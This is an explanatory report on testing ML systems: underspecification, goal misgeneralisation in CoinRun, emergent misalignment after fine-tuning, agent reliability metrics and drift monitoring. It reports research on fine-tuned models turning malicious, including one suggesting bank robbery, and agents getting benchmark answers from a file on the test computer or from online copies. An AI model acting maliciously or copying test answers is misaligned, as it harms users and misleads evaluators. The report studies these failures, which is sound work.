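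The team found a similar pattern in BERT, an early language model. They produced 100 versions that worked out whom a pronoun refers to, all with an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. For each version, they then measured the correlation between how strongly it linked occupations with gender and the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so versions with nearly the same accuracy relied on stereotypes to different degrees.

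The medical evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, but the test used only 287 such images. Ten copies of a dermatology model seemed to differ in how well they handled particular skin types, but sampling noise could explain the differences for most types.

Underspecification needs a different remedy from a shortcut that improves test accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower on the original test. In an underspecified problem, a better rule may score just as well on the usual test, but that test can't distinguish it from worse rules. A stress test result then applies only to the trained model that was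 tested, and a supplier who retrains with a new seed has to run the stress test again.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the examples so far, a wrong answer could come from either a wrong rule or a lack of skill. The two are easier to tell apart in a video game, where an observer can watch what the player does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

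Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin but reached the end, because it had kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout training, but it never distinguished collecting the coin from reaching the end.

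An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it often, because the coin may lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such a baseline is needed. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the standard agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

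In training, the coin also stood next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to go to the coin, to go to the wall or to go right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the last two by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, so its rule was to go right.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. The agent needed more variety in a maze game, where it had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent used location as a guide. It still did so unless the training levels spread the cheese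 over quite a large region around that corner.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem in general mathematical terms. If an agent's training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, the trained agent may pursue the other goal in new conditions. The result establishes that this can happen, but not how often it does.

### Wrong rules in language models

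A language model can also act as an agent in a simple game, reading a description of the scene and choosing each move. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such a test on a grid. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The key systematically affected which path the agent chose. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Because the paths were equally short, this is evidence of an unintended influence but not of lower accuracy.

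Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model that would fail more dramatically. They put the label "A" or "B" in front of multiple-choice questions and taught the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. At first the model imitated each about half the time. In their mathematical description, the model is a mixture of behaviours $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$, and its expected reward is

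$$\sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the average reward that behaviour $i$ earns in training. Reinforcement learning raises this sum by moving weight to the behaviours with the highest reward.

The team then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. A developer who tested only with label A would have seen a clear improvement. Barzdukas and colleagues caused this failure deliberately, so it shows that training can improve one score while ruining another, but not that ordinary training does so. The labels are artificial, but a model that can recognise a test has a similar cue.

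Emergent misalignment is a less contrived case. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on insecure code written in response to programming requests. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it also occurred after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

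The bad car advice fits at least two rules, "give bad advice about cars" and "behave like a malicious character", and only questions about other subjects can distinguish them. Wang and colleagues found evidence for the second rule inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, to find which features became more active after fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly affected misalignment, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code had caused.

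Several studies from 2026 support parts of this account:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. By strengthening single features they produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.
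- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the same questions beforehand.
- *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment without fine-tuning that put the same harmful text into a prompt in two ways. When the prompt presented harmful financial text as a demonstration, 27.5% of the answers to other questions were misaligned. When it presented the text as a document, none were.

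The main dispute is about how to measure misalignment. Most studies use a second language model to judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how they treated scores exactly at the threshold. When they fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd data, the rate was 5.9% for unpopular artistic tastes and 4.5% for toilet humour. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data taught a model a malicious rule. Larger effects are harder to dismiss. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of the open model Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%.

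Gupta and colleagues also object that fine-tuning may simply damage a model, which calls for the same separation of competence and rule-following as in CoinRun. Some of the same researchers then built a test that attempts it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using only questions from outside the subject of the training data. They tested general ability separately. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

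$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every scored answer shows the behaviour. A rise in deception from 60% to 77%, for example, gives a score of 0.425.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the team fine-tuned models on good answers to the same training prompts, the scores stayed near zero, so the content of the answers mattered, not just the fine-tuning. Ministral's score may be high partly because the model also lost 6.7 points of general ability. Qwen's may be low because the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of its unusual architecture and so had little effect. The team also trained each combination with only one random seed, and because of underspecification, another seed could change the results.

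Domingues and colleagues also scored their models on the eight questions that many earlier studies had used. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. We therefore learn little about which behaviours have changed when a model passes the eight-question test.

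### Features that testers did not think of

The main objection to all these tests is that testers can separate only the features they think of. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected its position mattered. A model that passes such a test may still rely on a feature nobody has varied. Researchers have offered three replies, each with some success.

Developers can vary the training data so that fewer shortcuts work. The CoinRun result shows that a little variety can be enough, but it has to be the right kind. The original levels already differed in their layout and obstacles, and the agent still learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Adding data can even create a shortcut. When the pneumonia researchers pooled data from two hospital systems with different rates of disease, the hospital became a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.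 Developers who rely on varied data still have to work out which correlations to break.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can reveal features that nobody had suspected. Saliency maps led DeGrave and colleagues to the position of patients' shoulders. When they moved the shoulders in one negative image to the top corners, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold, although the estimated probability stayed below 1%. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature sometimes signalled misalignment before their ordinary tests detected any.

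But interpretability tools can mislead in the same way as the models they examine. Gupta and colleagues found that deception probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, can flag honest text that shares surface features with deceptive text. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values next to the end wall. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from those values would have expected it to stop there, but it ran through. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) set up a CoinRun agent to ask for help when its internal state indicated trouble. It asked only after it had made mistakes, apparently because its internal state didn't represent the coin.

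The third reply is to search for failures automatically, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues did when they looked for groups of images in which the usual relation between scores reverses. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one possible shortcut in an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If such a model can tell COVID-19 cases from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one widely available dataset and none of the shortcuts they tested for in three others that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or posture.

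Retraining a model with many seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, requires no such list. If the copies diverge on a set of unusual cases, the training data did not determine some rule, even if nobody can yet name it. This method misses shortcuts that every copy learns. DeGrave and colleagues also trained several copies of their COVID-19 model, and the copies' AUROC on the Spanish images averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Their scores were fairly similar because they had all learned from data in which the same shortcuts worked.

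## Testing whether the same system gives the same answer

Retraining with a new random seed can change a model's answer about one person while its overall accuracy stays the same. When a system gives two different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one is wrong. Testers can therefore expose errors without labels by changing something that should make no difference and comparing the outputs. They can retrain the model, run it again, reword or reformat the input, or make one of its software tools fail.

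### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Suppose a bank trains two models to predict who will repay a loan, and each predicts correctly for 90% of applicants. If the models are wrong about entirely different applicants, they disagree on 20% of all applicants. Whether one of those people gets a loan depends on which model the bank happens to use. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it is how underspecification affects individual cases.

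Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose two measures of it for yes-or-no predictions. They start from the most accurate model they can find and collect all the models whose accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ lower. For a person with record $x$, let $n_1(x)$ be the number of models in this collection $R$ that predict "yes" and $n_0(x)$ the number that predict "no". The conflict ratio is

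$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_1(x),\, n_0(x)\}}{|R|}$$

which is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. The $\delta$-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above $\delta$. If 30 of 100 models would reject an applicant and 70 would accept, the conflict ratio is 0.3. That applicant counts towards the 0.2-ambiguity but not the 0.4-ambiguity.

Either the 30 models are wrong about this applicant or the 70 are, so the models' average error rate on the case is at least 30%. The same reasoning applies to every case, so the models' average error rate on a group of people is at least the average conflict ratio for that group, which anyone can calculate without labels. The ratio doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, because models that all agree may all be wrong.

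Researchers can list every model of comparable accuracy only for a few simple model types. Frohnapfel and colleagues approximated the full set with decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions. They trained many trees with different settings and random seeds, varied the training data in several ways, and kept the trees that were accurate enough.

They first tried this on invented data with known conflict ratios. Half of the points lay in two outer clusters, each with its own label. The other half lay in a middle cluster where the two labels were mixed at random, so the conflict ratio there was 0.5. When they trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points, the trees behaved similarly even in the middle cluster, which hid much of the conflict. Just 200 trees, each trained on its own random resample of 800 points, approximated the true ratios well. For decision trees,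 at least, a tester who changes only the seed and settings will miss many disputed cases.

The true conflict ratios in these data average 0.25, so no rule can be right more than 75% of the time in the long run. The best tree still scored 78.2% on the test set, probably because picking the best of thousands of models on a single test set favours lucky guesses.

The same pattern appeared in US census survey data, where the trees predicted whether a person had a job. Frohnapfel and colleagues then checked their shortcut against a complete list of simple decision trees for COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They found conflicting predictions for 48% of people with 500 trees, and for 52% with the complete list of more than two million.

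Those percentages are less alarming than they sound, because they include everyone for whom even one of the two million models disagrees with the rest. They also depend on $\varepsilon$, which was 10 percentage points in the employment test, so a tree that was right 68% of the time counted as comparable to the best one, which was right 77.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably came from models that a careful developer would have rejected.

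The argument doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if comparably accurate models split evenly over a job applicant, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that person, however accurate it is on average. They read the AI Act as calling for information about performance on specific persons as well as on whole datasets. They recommend that providers give deployers a way to calculate the conflict ratio for each new person, which might require storing only a few alternative models. They also recommend that deployers bring in human judgment on disputed cases.

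This would not change the accuracy of the installed model, but it would show where its answers are close to a coin toss. A human reviewer may not do better in those cases. In the middle cluster of the invented data, the inputs contained no information about the label, so a reviewer would need information that wasn't in the inputs.

A low conflict ratio is weaker evidence than a high one. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a ratio of zero may only mean the collection of models was too narrow. Models that have all learned the same shortcut, like the copies of the COVID-19 model, can also agree on a wrong diagnosis.

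### Why identical runs of a language model can differ

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt without being retrained. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

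The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example of eight numbers whose sum took 102 different values when a program added them in random orders.

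Thinking Machines disputes many engineers' assumption that the order varies because the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable times. A chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and the calculations a language model needs to produce text are repeatable in the same way.

Its explanation is instead that servers process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because that is faster. A user who sends the same prompt at a busy time and a quiet time can therefore get slightly different probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different text, and the two answers may diverge further.

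*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different texts. When the software kept the order of addition fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. This change slowed the model from 26 seconds to 42 in one comparison.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics chips also affect the output. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. A rounding difference in an early step can change the later steps and sometimes the answer. A benchmark score can therefore change when a customer runs the same model on different hardware.

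All 80 versions of an answer could be correct even though their texts differ, so testers have to check whether each run succeeds to measure accuracy.

### How consistently agents succeed

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with the help of software tools. They ran each task five times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

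$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

is the agent's outcome consistency. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An airline agent that grants the same valid refund request in three runs out of five scores only 0.04 on that task.

Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different consistency. Suppose agent A solves each of five tasks 80% of the time, while agent B always solves four of them and never solves the fifth. If runs are independent, the long-run figures are:

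| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Average chance of success in all five runs | 33% | 80% |
| Average chance of at least one success in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |

Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all repeated trials succeed, because a mean success rate doesn't show this difference. Agent B is easier to manage, since its owner can find the task it always fails and give that task to a person. But agent A's errors may be easier to reduce. If its tasks are yes-or-no questions, taking the majority answer from five runs would raise its accuracy to about 94%. Majority voting can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund.

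Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and must update a database correctly. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They set the temperature to 0 where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so some of their variation may come from random sampling.

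Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website lists outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87 across 15 agents, with a median of 0.70. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

The formula slightly overstates the consistency of unstable agents. With only five runs, a task that the agent solves half the time can't score 0 and would average 0.20. An earlier version of the formula understated consistency, giving zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. The final version of the Princeton University paper corrected this, so outcome-consistency figures from the preprint are not comparable with these.

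The final version also added four newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their overall reliability had improved much less. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models had become better at estimating their average success rate but, on GAIA, not noticeably better at telling which tasks they would fail.

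While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, and blocked these routes. An agent that copied the answers would score well on accuracy and consistency, but neither score would indicate how well it performs on tasks without published answers.

### Rewording the request and breaking the tools

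Rabanser and colleagues also changed the conditions between runs. They divided accuracy under the changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and capped the result at 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18%. The ratio, like the performance drop, therefore can't replace a measurement of accuracy. Because the ratio is capped at 1, chance falls in accuracy lower the score but chance rises above the ordinary level don't count, so a score slightly below 1 may be noise.

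For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For the format test, the researchers changed how tools presented data. In τ-bench, for example, a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and the names of data fields changed too. For the fault test, they made some calls to tools fail, most often with a timeout or a server error. The tracker gives these results for the 15 agents:

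| Change | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Agents at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Different data formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.96 | 2 |

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with changes in wording. This may be partly because the fault test is mild. According to the published pseudocode, 20% of calls trigger a fault, but the software around the tool then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent would therefore see an error in only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or about 2%, of its calls. A high score on this test is weak evidence that an agent would cope with a booking system that is down for an hour.

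The researchers also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark. Pan and colleagues cite fault-injection experiments in which reliability depended on the supporting software as well as the model, so the same model could do better or worse in another product.

The rewording results are more relevant to deployed accuracy, because real users write in fragments and make typos. If an agent scores 80% on the original tasks and 72% on the reworded ones, and half of its users write in the hurried style, its accuracy would be about 76%, other things being equal. The effect depends on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, perhaps because a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search and the error then grows with each step.

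Rewording can also change the task. One GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A reworded version asks directly about Paris, which saves the agent a step, and asks for "recent" data rather than the most recent. To measure sensitivity to wording alone, a tester has to check that each version has the same answer and is about as difficult.

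### Stable but wrong, or too unstable for one test

The least accurate of the 15 agents on the Princeton tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time, yet it had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80, mainly because it kept failing. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* also lists a consistency of 0.72 for an agent that was 20.0% accurate and 0.70 for one that was 71.5% accurate.

Part of this follows from the formula. If an agent's overall accuracy is $A$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2A-1)^2$. The minimum is about 0.44 for the agent with 16.7% accuracy, while an agent with 50% accuracy could score 0. Outcome consistency is therefore most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy. It also measures only success and failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question gets a perfect score of 1 on that question.

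Low consistency makes accuracy harder to measure. Because $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, an agent's true consistency $C$ determines how much its score on a fixed set of $T$ tasks varies from run to run. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a score from one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-C}{4T}}$$

For an agent with a consistency of 0.70 on the 26 tasks from τ-bench, the standard error of a single run's score is about 5.4 percentage points. Two runs of the same agent could easily differ by 8 points, and a developer might mistake that difference for an improvement. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error to 2.4 points. One run is enough for a perfectly consistent agent, because a second would give the same score.

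Repeating those 26 tasks makes the agent's score on them more precise, but it can't show how the agent would do on requests they don't cover.

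## Detecting drift in the inputs of a deployed model

Developers can check whether a deployed system is receiving unfamiliar cases by running a drift test, which statistically compares recent inputs with reference data. The test needs no labels, so it is useful when correct answers arrive late. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that takes on 100 customers whose predicted risk of defaulting over the next year averages 5%. The bank has to wait a year to compare the actual number of defaults with the predicted five. Until then, it can at least check whether its new customers resemble those in the data it used to build the model.

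### From raw data to an alarm

The bank chooses a reference sample and a recent sample, reduces each case to a few numbers, measures the difference between the samples, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set threshold.

If the reference sample is the original test set, an alarm means the test score may no longer apply. Some monitors use last month's data instead, which can hide a slow change. Suppose group A's share of patients falls by two percentage points a month, from 80% to 50% over 15 months. Each month's data looks almost the same as the previous month's, although the total change is large. A longer window of recent data contains more cases but delays the alarm.

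An X-ray image has many thousands of pixels, and few tests work well on so many numbers at once, so a monitor has to reduce the data first. It might use a few measured features, such as age and blood pressure, a summary of the model's internal activity, or only the model's outputs. The monitor can't detect a change that the reduction removes.

### Four ways to compare two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits a single number with a natural order, such as age or income. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ be the share of cases in each sample with a value of at most $z$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

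$$D = \max_z \left|F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

If 40% of the reference patients and 55% of recent patients are aged 60 or under, $D$ is at least 0.15. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a $D$ at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. An alarm at the 5% level means the p-value is below 0.05. The test doesn't suit categories without an order, such as whether a customer applied online, by phone or at a branch.

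The population stability index works for categories and for numbers sorted into bins, and is the usual choice in banking. If $q_j$ is the share of reference cases in bin $j$ and $p_j$ the share of recent cases, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The index is 0 if the two samples have the same share of data in each bin, and it grows as the shares move apart. If a bin is empty in one sample but not the other, the index is infinite, so analysts usually merge small bins or add a small number to each count.

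Both of these methods look at one feature at a time. They would miss a change in which age and blood pressure each keep the same distribution but older patients no longer have higher blood pressure. Maximum mean discrepancy can detect such a change because it compares whole cases. It uses a function $k(x,y)$, called a kernel, that is close to 1 for similar cases and close to 0 for very different ones. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the reference distribution and $y$ and $y'$ from the new one, its square is

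$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

If the distributions are the same, a reference case is on average as similar to a new case as to another reference case, and the difference is zero. To get a p-value, the monitor pools the two samples, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the observed one. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, which makes the method slow on large samples.

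The classifier two-sample test trains a second model to tell reference cases from recent ones, then tests it on cases it hasn't seen. If the samples are of equal size and don't differ, the second model will be right about half the time. With $N$ held-out cases, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{0.25/N}$, so an accuracy of 55% on 400 cases is two standard errors above chance. This test suits images and text, because the second model can learn which features have changed. Engineers can also see what is new by looking at the cases that the second model most confidently identifies as recent.

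### What the stability index implies about accuracy

In the two-group example, the model lost 7.5 points of accuracy when group A's share of patients fell from 80% to 50%. For that change in the mix, the stability index is

$$(0.5-0.8)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + (0.5-0.2)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.42$$

Monitoring teams commonly treat an index above 0.25 as a major change, so this shift would correctly raise an alarm. But the index doesn't measure which group the model handles better. Swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves it unchanged, so a hospital that moves from 50/50 to 80/20 also gets 0.42, even though accuracy has risen by 7.5 points.

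The table adds three cases. In one, doctors adopt a new definition of the disease, which lowers the model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points in both groups even though the mix of patients stays the same. In another, patients switch from booking by phone to booking online, and the model is equally accurate for both. The last is the earlier flu example, in which the share of patients with flu rises from 5% to 30%. A model trained in summer predicts "no flu" for everyone, whether or not they have a fever.

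| Change | Stability index | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A falls from 80% to 50% of patients | 0.42 | 90% | 82.5% |
| Group A rises from 50% to 80% of patients | 0.42 | 82.5% | 90% |
| Phone bookings fall from 80% to 50% | 0.42 | 90% | 90% |
| New definition of the disease, same patients | 0 | 90% | 82.5% |
| Flu season (index for fever) | 0.19 | 95% | 70% |

The largest loss of accuracy occurs in flu season, when the index stays below the alarm line. A change in the definition of the disease is concept drift without covariate shift, and no test on the inputs can detect it, because the inputs stay the same. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) studied such cases in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, using a simulation built from survey data on mental health in the technology industry. They strengthened or weakened one cause-and-effect relation at a time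 and found losses of accuracy that standard statistical monitors did not reveal. The simulation shows that such losses are possible, but not how common they are.

Inferring stable accuracy from stable inputs means assuming that the right answer for each input hasn't changed. If a drift detector raises an alarm, accuracy has not necessarily fallen, because the new inputs may be no harder for the model.

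### Where the alarm lines come from

The usual rule is that an index below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the model needs rebuilding. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who also named the index. Lewis gave them in an example, without stating a statistical hypothesis or the size of shift they should detect. The thresholds also vary between sources, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2.

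The customary cutoffs for the index don't take its statistical theory into account. If the population hasn't changed, the sample size $n$ times the index approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, where $B$ is the number of bins. Chance alone therefore gives an average index of about $(B-1)/n$, which is 0.18 with ten bins and 50 cases. The second column below gives the value that the index would exceed only 5% of the time by this theory. The other columns give the results of Potgieter and colleagues' simulations with ten bins.

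| Recent cases | 5% significance line | Alarms at 0.25 with no shift | Alarms at 0.25 with a true index of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.085 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.034 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

With 50 cases, the fixed threshold gives a false alarm almost a quarter of the time. Potgieter and colleagues also count it as a failure that the rule rarely reacts to the moderate shift when there are 500 cases. This is less clearly a failure, because an index that correctly measures 0.1 should stay below 0.25. Whether the rule should have raised an alarm depends on how much the shift reduces accuracy. In the two-group example, an index of 0.1 corresponds to a mix of about 66/34 and a 3.5-point loss of accuracy, which many hospitals would want to know about.

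Replacing the fixed threshold with a significance test creates the opposite problem in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank with 100,000 customers whose share of men goes from 50% to 50.5%. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects the hypothesis of no change, although few people would rebuild a model over half a percentage point.

Both research teams therefore recommend that the bank first decide how large a change it can tolerate. Potgieter and colleagues test whether the share of any category has moved by more than a chosen amount $\delta$, such as five percentage points, and adjust the alarm threshold for the sample size. If the accuracy within each group is known, it can be used to choose $\delta$. The two-group model is 25 points less accurate on group B, so a shift of $\delta$ towards that group lowers overall accuracy by $25\delta$ points.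 A hospital that could accept a loss of two points would set $\delta$ at 8%. This calculation assumes that accuracy within each group stays fixed, so it covers only changes in the mix of groups.

Another option is to report the uncertainty in the index. In *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) calculated weekly 95% confidence bands for the index of one input, the number of credit inquiries per loan applicant. The index jumped in April 2020, but the band was very wide because lockdown had reduced applications to as few as 82 a week. From May onwards the index was lower but still elevated, and the band stayed above zero. They conclude that only the change from May onwards was real drift, although the April jump was larger.

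### The cost of testing every day

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20, on average, if nothing has changed. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

A monitor that tests 14 features separately every day runs 420 tests in a 30-day month. With a 5% false alarm rate per test, it produces an average of 21 false alarms a month. Engineers who receive that many will probably start to ignore them.

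The simplest way to limit false alarms from repeated tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 tests in a month, each one uses a level of 0.17%, and the chance of any false alarm during the month is at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With 200 cases in each sample, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has to reach about 19 percentage points, instead of 14, to raise an alarm. The correction requires the number of tests to be fixed in advance, but a deployed model may run for years.

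A CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control, suits continuous monitoring better. It keeps a running total of how far each day's measurement $d_t$ exceeds an allowance $k$,

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + d_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a limit. A small change that persists will eventually trigger it, while an isolated bad day usually won't. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions several uses of these charts in medical imaging. The limit still involves a choice between false alarms and slow detection.

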